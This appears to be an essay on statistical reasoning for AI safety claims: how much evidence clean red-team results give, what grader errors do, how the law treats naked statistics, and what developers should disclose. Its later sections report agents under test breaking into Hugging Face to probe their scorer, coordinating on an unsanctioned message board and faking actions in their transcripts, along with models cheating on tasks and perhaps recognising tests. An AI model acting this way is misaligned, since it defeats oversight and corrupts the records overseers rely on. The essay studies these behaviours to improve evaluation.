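| Higher rate, compared with half of it | Chance that 520 prompts come out clean at the higher rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
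|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

How far the odds must fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay would want to cut them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the failure rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

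Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds on a given testing budget. If the budget allows at most 100,000 independent prompts, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds for failure rates below about 1 in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur advises looking for other evidence instead of continuing to enlarge the benchmark.

A better test can sometimes replace a larger one. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that ratio at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure gives a ratio of only 0.67. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore indicates a good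 test only if the attacks mostly fail on acceptable ones.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To estimate the 90%, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. To estimate the 10%, they need to know how often the attacks work on acceptable models. Kaur writes that laboratories often build reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A model that recognises the test could also behave differently from the reference model.

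Kaur's mathematics is simple and easy to check. The harm rates are less well supported, because Kaur took them from a few published estimates and applied the same ones to every benchmark. The preprint therefore shows what a test of a given size could establish at an assumed rate, not how often any current model fails.

### One failure against a clean result

Kaur finds that a single harmful answer counts for more than a clean test only when failures are rare. Neither result is strong evidence in the earlier example, which uses 520 prompts to compare failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Exactly one failure gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate, while a clean result gives 1 ÷ 0.77, or 1.30, in favour of the lower one.

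For common failures the order is reversed, and Kaur emphasises that at 1 in 100 a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. At this rate, both results are evidence for the safer hypothesis. A model that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in 520, and one that fails once in 200 should fail two or three times, so seeing only one failure favours the lower rate.

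With 520 prompts and this pair of hypotheses, a clean result outweighs one failure when the higher hypothesized failure rate is above about 1 in 750. Above about 1 in 375, the failure no longer counts against the model. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the higher rate is between those two values, so Kaur's reversal supports clean results less than it seems to.

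Everything here depends on which rates Kaur chose to compare. The same formula gives very different answers for other pairs:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Ratio after no failures in 520 | Ratio after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Zero | 0.59 | The lower rate is impossible |

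Ratios above 1 favour the higher failure rate. A single failure is weak evidence against a developer's claim that its model is twice as safe as the last one, but it raises the odds sixtyfold against a claim that the model almost never fails. The developer should name both rates before the test, because choosing them after seeing the result would let it make one failure look trivial or a test with no failures look impressive.

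The comparison of rates also leaves out the fact that one reproducible failure proves the model is capable of the harm. An attacker who wants a weapon recipe may need only one answer.

### Tasks with several steps

An agent that has to pass several milestones to cause harm rarely completes the whole task in a test, so testers often start it from a prepared state before each milestone and see whether it gets past that one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) examines what it means if the agent fails every time. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails in real use.

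In a record that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, two early Gemini models each made ten runs at each of a task's four milestones and failed all forty. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed this record, seeking 97.5% confidence that an agent with such a record had at most a 1% chance of completing the task. They then calculated how many attempts the agent could make in use before this guarantee no longer held, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

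| What a failed attempt costs the agent | Attempts covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|
| All its progress | 169 by a formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Only that attempt | 10 |

The calculation uses the formula for a clean result and assumes that the chance of passing is the same at every milestone. Forty failures in a row have a probability of 2.5% when that chance is about 8.8%. An agent that loses all its progress after a failure must pass four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, from any given starting point. It needs a great many attempts before its overall chance of success reaches 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Its chance of getting at least four is about 0.8% in ten attempts and about 1.2% in eleven.

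The difference grows with the number of attempts. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at such a task, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs if every failure erased all progress, and about 16 million if none did. An agent that can save files or keep a stolen password is closer to the second case, so testers reporting on such a task have to state which case applies.

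All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which their calculation doesn't test. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use never exceeds its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or if the attempts share a hidden cause of success. The guarantee also fails if the agent finds a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

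### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Software engineers encountered the same limit decades ago. In a 1993 paper that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing could not demonstrate the reliability demanded of the most critical software. The traditional target for such systems in aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than three centuries, and any change to the software would be a reason to start again.

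Bayesian reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then sees n trials without a failure. The probability that the next n trials will also have no failures is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1). After 299 prompts without a failure, that is 300 ÷ 599, or just over half. A record without failures is a reasonable basis for expecting a similar record to follow, but it gives little assurance about a period of use a thousand times as long.

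An assessor can do better with other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof that makes a low failure rate plausible. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend them all. From 2011, Littlewood, Robin Bloomfield (one of the two researchers behind Assurance 2.0) and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of the assessor's beliefs and assumes the worst about the rest.

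Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, from how engineers built the system, that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses. She wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst case that fits her belief puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a test is least likely to expose a system that breaks the claim. After n clean trials, her confidence in the claim is at least:

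(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This comes to 93.5% after 520 trials and reaches 95% after 830. Without the earlier belief, a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials. (The two percentages don't mean quite the same thing, since only the first is the probability that the claim is true.)

The method only partly answers Littlewood and Strigini. If the assessor had initially believed only that the system probably fails at most once in 1,000 uses, the worst case would put both groups at almost the same failure rate. Her confidence would then stay at 90%, however many trials she ran without a failure. She gains from testing only if she already has good reason to believe something stronger than she wants to claim. Nuclear engineers can look for that reason in design records, but the developer of a language model has much less evidence on which to base a figure like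 the 90%.

### What was left out, and who marked the answers

All the calculations so far assume that the published test was the only one run. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. If its developer tests it on twenty such sets of prompts, the chance that at least one set produces no failures is about 64%. If the developer then publishes only that set, everything in the report could be accurate, but the result would not support a 1% bound on the failure rate.

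*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models there in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good models took one test, the best score would typically be about two standard errors too high through luck alone. Meta's variants were presumably not equally good, so this figure doesn't measure how much the company gained. But readers who saw only the winning score could not adjust for the other 26 variants.

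Developers can also repeat a test without trying to make the model look good. For example, a developer might find five harmful answers, train the model to avoid them and run the same prompts again. If the second run produces no harmful answers, the model may be safer or may only have learned those prompts, and the developer can tell which only by testing it on new ones.

Whether it is misleading to report the best score from many attempts depends on the claim. On a hacking test, reporting a model's best score across many prompts and tools is cautious, because an attacker would also try many. But if testers try many versions of a refusal test and report the best score, they hide failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advice from government bodies in ten jurisdictions, accepts that evaluators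 may need to refine a test as they go, but asks them to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

A language model often grades the answers, and its mistakes also affect the measured failure rate. Suppose the grader catches 70% of harmful answers and flags none of the 299 independent answers in a test. The test then puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate of answers that are both harmful and caught, so the upper bound on the rate of all harmful answers is 1% ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4%. If the grader catches only 10% of harmful answers, that bound rises to 10%.

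False alarms distort the rate in the other direction. If 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 100 false alarms, and around nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Human reviewers can correct false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but they also need to read some of the answers the grader passed to find harmful ones it missed.

The International Network wants evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This works for common mistakes, but when failures are rare, a representative sample contains hardly any. If reviewers read 300 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of all unflagged answers could still be harmful, by the rule of three. To measure how many failures the automated grader misses, evaluators need to plant answers they know to be harmful and count how many it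 catches.

### The minimum to disclose

In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result for a harm rate with a yes-or-no outcome that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another. A developer needs this information to compute the rule of three or a design effect for its readers, and it already has most of it when the test ends.

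Official guidance in the United States fills part of the gap. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three sections covers how to analyse and report results. NIST has also been drafting a general method for planning AI evaluations, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). A third draft, on public documentation for AI, was open for comment until September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

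NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) draws the most useful distinction, between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test might contain unusually easy or hard questions. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population. Safety claims nearly always concern the wider population.

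NIST also recommends statistical models that separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. Their results varied more from question to question on one task, and were less consistent on repeats of the same question on the other. The average doesn't distinguish these patterns, but in a safety test the first suggests that a few prompts reliably cause harm, and the second suggests that a user could get a harmful answer by asking repeatedly.

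The table lists the minimum to report with any statistical claim in a safety case, along with the sources that call for each item or explain why it is needed.

| What to disclose | Source |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and whether it covers only the tested prompts or a wider population | NIST |
| Where the prompts came from and how closely they match real use | Kaur, Wiesbrock and the International Network |
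| The number of failures and of trials in the same unit, with the number of responses per prompt | Kaur |
| How the prompts are grouped, and the correlation assumed | Kaur |
| An interval or upper bound, with the assumptions behind it | Kaur and NIST |
| The two rates compared, chosen in advance, and the likelihood ratio | Kaur |
| How often the same test catches a model known to be dangerous | Kaur |
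| How the grader's scores compare with human judgements | International Network |
| Every version of the test, and what changed between them | International Network |
| For tasks with several steps, what a failed attempt erases | Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues |

The official guidance is strongest on ordinary benchmarks, where a model gets some answers right and some wrong. NIST's January draft covers only automated benchmarks, although the center expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of test. The International Network's document leaves out red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave and the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't cover red-teaming that finds no problems, which is the kind of result readers are most likely to need help with. Kaur's template covers such results in detail, but it is one researcher's proposal and no developer has to follow it.

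A developer could meet most of this minimum in a short paragraph. If the 500 prompts came in 50 groups of ten and the grader caught 45 of 50 planted harmful answers, the developer could replace "We observed no harmful outputs" with "The grader flagged none of 500 answers, one to each prompt. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 within groups and a grader that misses one harmful answer in ten, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 2.3% for requests like these. We ran the test three times on different versions of the model, and this is the third result." A reader who had expected a bound of 0.6% could then see which assumptions account for the difference, and ask for the other two results.

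## When is a statistical conclusion not enough for a particular case?

A developer can report a failure rate with all its assumptions and still not know what happened in a particular incident. Since the 1970s, lawyers and philosophers have argued about whether a statistic about a group can ever justify a verdict on one of its members. Their standard examples are much simpler than an AI system.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case where a statistical conclusion is not enough in his 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator, John, but can show only that he was there. Since 501 spectators didn't pay, the probability that John is a gatecrasher is 0.501. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the claim is more likely true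 than not, so the organisers should win. By the same argument, they should win against every other spectator and collect 1,000 entry fees when only 501 people owe one.

In the other standard example, a bus runs somebody off the road, and the only evidence of who owns it is that one company operates four-fifths of the buses on the route. Harvard's *Blue Bus*, a classroom version, credits the problem to a 1971 article by the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The problem is based on a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the highest court in Massachusetts ruled against a driver who had little evidence that the bus was the company's beyond the fact that the company ran buses on the route.

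Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence, meaning a frequency without any evidence about the particular event. Most people who hear the examples accept the probabilities but still think John and the bus company should win.

### Mrs Prob's dog

The psychologist Gary Wells tested this reaction in 1992. His participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind, against the Blue Bus Company. A bus had killed her dog, and only two bus companies, Blue Bus and Grey Bus, used the road. One group learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the bus traffic. Another group learned that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident, and that his log was right 80% of the time.

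Both groups put the probability that a blue bus did it at about 80% on average. But only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

Wells also tested tyre-track evidence. In one version, an official testified that the tracks at the scene matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Grey Bus's, and most jurors refused to find Blue Bus liable. In another, the official said he believed a blue bus was responsible, based on a technique that was right 80% of the time. Jurors who heard this version were much more willing to find the company liable, though the probability was again the same.

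Wells thought that people give weight to evidence only if the truth about the case would affect whether they believed the evidence. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's log was wrong, but the traffic figures were right whichever bus did it. According to Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the effect but found evidence against Wells's explanation. They also found that jurors accepted a conclusion from a computer program as readily as one from a human witness. The best predictor they found was how easily jurors could imagine that a grey bus had killed the dog, but it explained only part of the difference.

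These experiments show how people react to a short written case, but not whether the reaction is right. Several philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify it.

### What do the traffic figures lack?

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a defendant must have a suitable causal connection with what the defendant did. A passing blue bus would have caused the attendant's entry in the log, but the accident did not help produce the traffic figures. The gatecrasher case is harder for this theory to explain. If John climbed the fence, he is one of the 501 non-payers, so his act helped cause the statistic. Thomson could answer that this is the wrong kind of connection because the count would include him in the same way as anybody else, but she would then need to say what the right kind is.

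David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, sensitivity, in 2012. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. If a grey bus had killed the dog, the attendant would probably have written "grey bus", but Blue Bus would still have had 80% of the traffic.

They recognised that a court might reasonably care more about being right than about having sensitive beliefs, so they added an argument about incentives. If the organisers can win against anyone in the seats, paying at the gate doesn't protect John from a lawsuit, and he loses one reason to pay. This argument works well for the rodeo but less well for buses, since a company that has to pay for accidents still saves money by having fewer of them. If courts accepted the traffic figures, they would instead distort the incentives between companies, because Blue Bus would pay for every accident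 with an unidentified bus, though it causes only about 80% of them, and Grey Bus would pay for none.

On a third view, which the philosopher Martin Smith sets out on Oxford University Press's blog, what matters is whether a mistake would need explaining. If the attendant logged a blue bus and the bus was grey, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lapse of attention. If somebody relied on the traffic figures and the bus was grey, there is nothing to explain, because they had only bet on the more common colour.

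The examples separate the three theories better than the arguments for them do:

| | Traffic figures | Weigh attendant's log | Tyre tracks | DNA match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event help to cause the evidence? (Thomson) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would the evidence probably have been different if somebody else had done it? (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would a mistake need explaining? (Smith) | No | Yes | No | No, if it is a chance match |
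| Do people or courts usually accept it? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The tyre tracks are a problem for the first two theories. The bus that killed the dog made the tracks, and most grey buses would have left different ones, but Wells's jurors were still reluctant. Smith's view fits their verdict because a few grey buses do have matching tyres, so a mistake would need no special explanation. The view has trouble with DNA for the same reason, since somebody has to be the one person in a million who matches by chance, and no one needs to explain why it was this person.

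### Perhaps the intuition is wrong

The simplest reply is that a high probability is enough and that people are wrong to resist it. Krauss defends this position for both criminal and civil cases in *Statistical Evidence* (2022), against what he describes as a consensus. Richard Eggleston was an early defender of the rodeo organisers, in a 1980 article cited in *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015).

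Supporters of this view argue that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and easy to influence, so a court that prefers them to good statistics will make more mistakes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Legal Probabilism*, 2021). Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers a case in which 24 of 25 prisoners killed a guard and nobody can tell which one refused. Convicting any one of them would carry an obvious 4% risk of error. A conviction based on an eyewitness may carry a larger risk, but it is easier to overlook because nobody can put a number on it. Shaviro doubts that the difference in how obvious the risks are could alone matter much morally.

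The strength of the reply depends on the numbers. Courts would be wrong 499 times if they found all 1,000 spectators liable and 501 times if they found none liable, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either policy. With the buses, 100 similar verdicts against Blue Bus would include about 20 mistakes, and 100 in its favour about 80. Anybody who sides with Blue Bus has to believe that something justifies 60 extra wrong verdicts. The philosopher Ross argues that the considerations of justice that bear on verdicts should lead people to reconsider their intuition about this case and to reject blanket criticism of bare statistics.

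The law may also accept statistics more readily than philosophers assume. Allen and Smiciklas argue that American law has no general aversion to them and that even naked statistics can support a verdict if reliable enough. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman developed cancer because of a drug that many companies had sold, and she couldn't identify the maker. California's Supreme Court let her recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The same rule would make Blue Bus pay 80% of the damages in each case, which is about what it owes over many accidents.

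DNA is the most important statistical evidence that courts accept. In a "cold hit", the police find a suspect by searching a database, and the match may be almost the only evidence against him. A Missouri court held in 2008 that a match can be enough to convict if the chance of another source is one in a quintillion and casual contact wouldn't explain why the DNA was there.

Part of the difference from the bus case is simply the size of the number. At one in a quintillion (a 1 with 18 zeros), the chance that anyone else alive shares the profile, identical twins aside, is around 1 in 100 million, and a laboratory mistake is a far greater worry. A weaker match is a different matter. If 1 in 100 million people share a profile and 300 million others could have committed the crime, about three of them would match, and without other evidence the probability that the suspect is the source is only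 about 25%. That is worse than the evidence against Blue Bus, although "1 in 100 million" sounds much more impressive than "80%". (To read it as the chance that he is innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy.)

Some defenders of probability think that the bus case doesn't reach the threshold. David Kaye argued in 1979 that a court should be suspicious when a claimant offers only a market share, and should lower its probability estimate. The driver could have asked for timetables or garage records. This argument doesn't help with the rodeo, where no better evidence exists, but it works well when the missing evidence should be easy to get. That is usually true for AI developers, because their systems keep logs.

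### Which group does the case belong to?

Even someone willing to decide a case by frequency has to choose which frequency to use. This is the reference class problem, where a reference class is the group whose frequency we apply to a particular case. The Stanford entry gives the example of a person who smokes and also exercises regularly. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of people who exercise regularly get lung cancer, neither figure is obviously this person's risk. Similarly, John is a spectator at a rodeo where 50.1% of spectators didn't pay, but he may also be a churchgoer, a pensioner or a man with three convictions for trespassing, and the rate of non-payment may differ in each of these groups.

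Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file, and its developer wants to know whether the agent was hiding something. In an invented set of past deletions, agents were hiding something in 2% of all cases, 15% of cases involving this model, and 60% of cases where the task was impossible. This deletion belongs to all three groups, so a developer that wants to sound reassuring can truthfully report the 2%.

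Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve this, because narrow groups contain few cases. Perhaps only four earlier deletions involved this model and an impossible task. Even if none of the four was an attempt to hide anything, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such attempts would be about 53%. If the developer keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only the current deletion, with no earlier cases from which to estimate a rate.

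Critics of this argument correctly note that it applies to every kind of evidence. For example, witnesses who give detailed descriptions tend to be right and nervous witnesses tend to be wrong, but the same witness may be both detailed and nervous. However, a court can ask the witness what she saw and compare her answer with other evidence from the same event. Similarly, the developer can read what the agent wrote before it deleted the file.

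### A rate, or what one system did

Statistical evidence is enough for many conclusions about AI. A claim about a failure rate, or a comparison of two models' rates, is about a group of cases, so a large enough sample of the right requests can support it even if nobody knows why a particular answer was harmful.

A claim about what one system did on one occasion, or why, needs records of that occasion. Schauer (2021) points out in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* that real legal cases start with someone alleging a particular act, whereas the rodeo example seems to start with a defendant and then look for some unspecified thing he may have done. Investigations of AI incidents also start with an allegation of a particular act.

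In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as one might guess.

METR based this on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them compare what an agent told the others with its written reasoning at the time.

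The order of events is the best evidence for METR's reading. Days before the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that would earn a pass, so they had little reason for stealing them. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. They went looking for other runs of the test at Hugging Face, hoping these would reveal more about the scorer.

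Suppose that in nine out of ten earlier incidents, agents that broke out of a test were trying to get the answers. That would have been a good reason to check for this motive first. But the statistic covers only earlier incidents, so it would have been the same whatever these agents wanted. Anyone who had relied on it to conclude that they wanted the answers would probably have been wrong.

The incident includes a case similar to the rodeo. Of the 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack and still active, over 90% joined in. Someone who knew only that a particular agent was among the 533 could say with more than 90% probability that it took part, which is a much stronger case than the organisers have against John. Because the transcripts are available, nobody has to rely on that probability alone to judge whether the agent took part.

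Transcripts can also be unreliable evidence of what an agent did. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had faked actions, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. A successful fake looks the same whatever the agent really did, so, like the traffic figures, it can't show what happened in a particular case. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which matters more than the recorded commands as evidence of motive.

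Records can also be incomplete. The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which is a poor way to learn what the agents had been trying to do beforehand. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the message board, and some of these overlapped with the first batch. METR then took 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and estimated that its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

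The weakest step is probably the reading of the transcripts. Most were far too long for people to read in six days, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR worried that this made the account of the agents' reasoning too charitable. METR calls its answers preliminary, and "seemed primarily motivated" is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

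"Why did it happen?" can also be a question about training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an answer would include whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs that rewarded it. The August investigation didn't cover this. Its transcripts may show what the agents were trying to achieve, but explaining how they came to act this way would require training records and probably experiments.

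### Safe because the last one was

Developers often argue that a new model is safe because it resembles an older one. This argument falls between the two kinds of claim, because its conclusion is about the new model but much of its evidence comes from the older one.

In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was "sufficiently similar to Claude Opus 4.5 in its training and its capabilities" to be very unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. METR objected that the changes in training might be too large to support this conclusion, based partly on private information from Anthropic and partly on its own measurements of Opus 4.6's capabilities. METR rated the problem as minor and still agreed with Anthropic's wider claim that models trained under the company's current practices are relatively unlikely to have such goals.

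Readers can't inspect the private part, but METR published some reasons to doubt the resemblance. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warns that neither comparison was rigorous, because the set-up and the checks for cheating differed. Cheating on a task is also very different from having dangerous goals. Still, the two models apparently differed in one kind of misbehaviour, and the argument depends on their being alike in how they misbehave.

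The reference class problem applies here too. Opus 4.6 can be grouped with models that Anthropic trained by similar methods, with models that cheat on long tasks, or with models more capable than any the company had tested before. Each of these groups is tiny. Even if ten earlier models were independent and known for certain to have no dangerous goals, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous goals would be about 26%.

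The argument can still be stronger than an appeal to frequency alone. Opus 4.5's record is insensitive on its own, because it would have been the same whatever Opus 4.6 turned out to be like. But the two models have a common origin. An engineer can trust a second bridge because it follows the drawings of the first and she knows that the drawings determine the strength. A developer could make this kind of argument if it knew which parts of training had made the old model safe and could show that it hadn't changed them. Nobody understands training that well yet, so the developer also needs to test the new model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 directly, but METR doubted that the tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised them.

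It also helps to write down when the resemblance would no longer count as evidence. Anthropic's report listed the claims that would have to stay true for its assessment to apply to other models in the near future. METR mostly agreed with the list but wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Without such a list, small differences can add up unnoticed when a developer compares each model in a series only with the one before.

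### Blame and risk

Much of the resistance to naked statistics concerns blame. In experiments that Hal Arkes and colleagues published in 2012, jurors were much more likely to side with the Blue Bus Company if they thought it unfair to blame the company without proof that its bus hit the dog. A verdict against the company is a finding that its bus did, and the company can fairly object that nobody has shown this if the only evidence is that it runs most of the buses.

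Preventing harm doesn't involve accusing a particular person or company of wrongdoing. The rodeo organisers can build a higher fence next year because 501 people got in without paying, and they don't need to know who any of them were. A safety inspector with time to check ten buses can reasonably choose most of them from the company with the most traffic.

A regulator deciding whether to delay an AI model is in the inspector's position. Suppose there is a 20% chance the model has a flaw that would cause a serious accident, and a month's delay would let the developer find and fix it. No court would hold the developer responsible for an accident on a probability of 20%. But the delay is justified if the accident would do more than five times as much damage as the delay. The regulator doesn't have to believe the model is dangerous, let alone that anyone did something wrong.

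The probability still has to be well founded, because a regulator that picks an alarming reference class can stop a harmless model as easily as a developer that picks a reassuring class can release a dangerous model. The developer deserves to know which reference class the regulator used and why. The regulator should also prefer measures that it can reverse when better evidence arrives.

If the same regulator wants to fine the developer for hiding the flaw, it is accusing the developer and needs evidence about that developer in particular. It would have to use documents and test logs to show what the staff knew and when. If nine in ten companies in a similar position had known about such flaws, the regulator would have a reason to ask for the documents.
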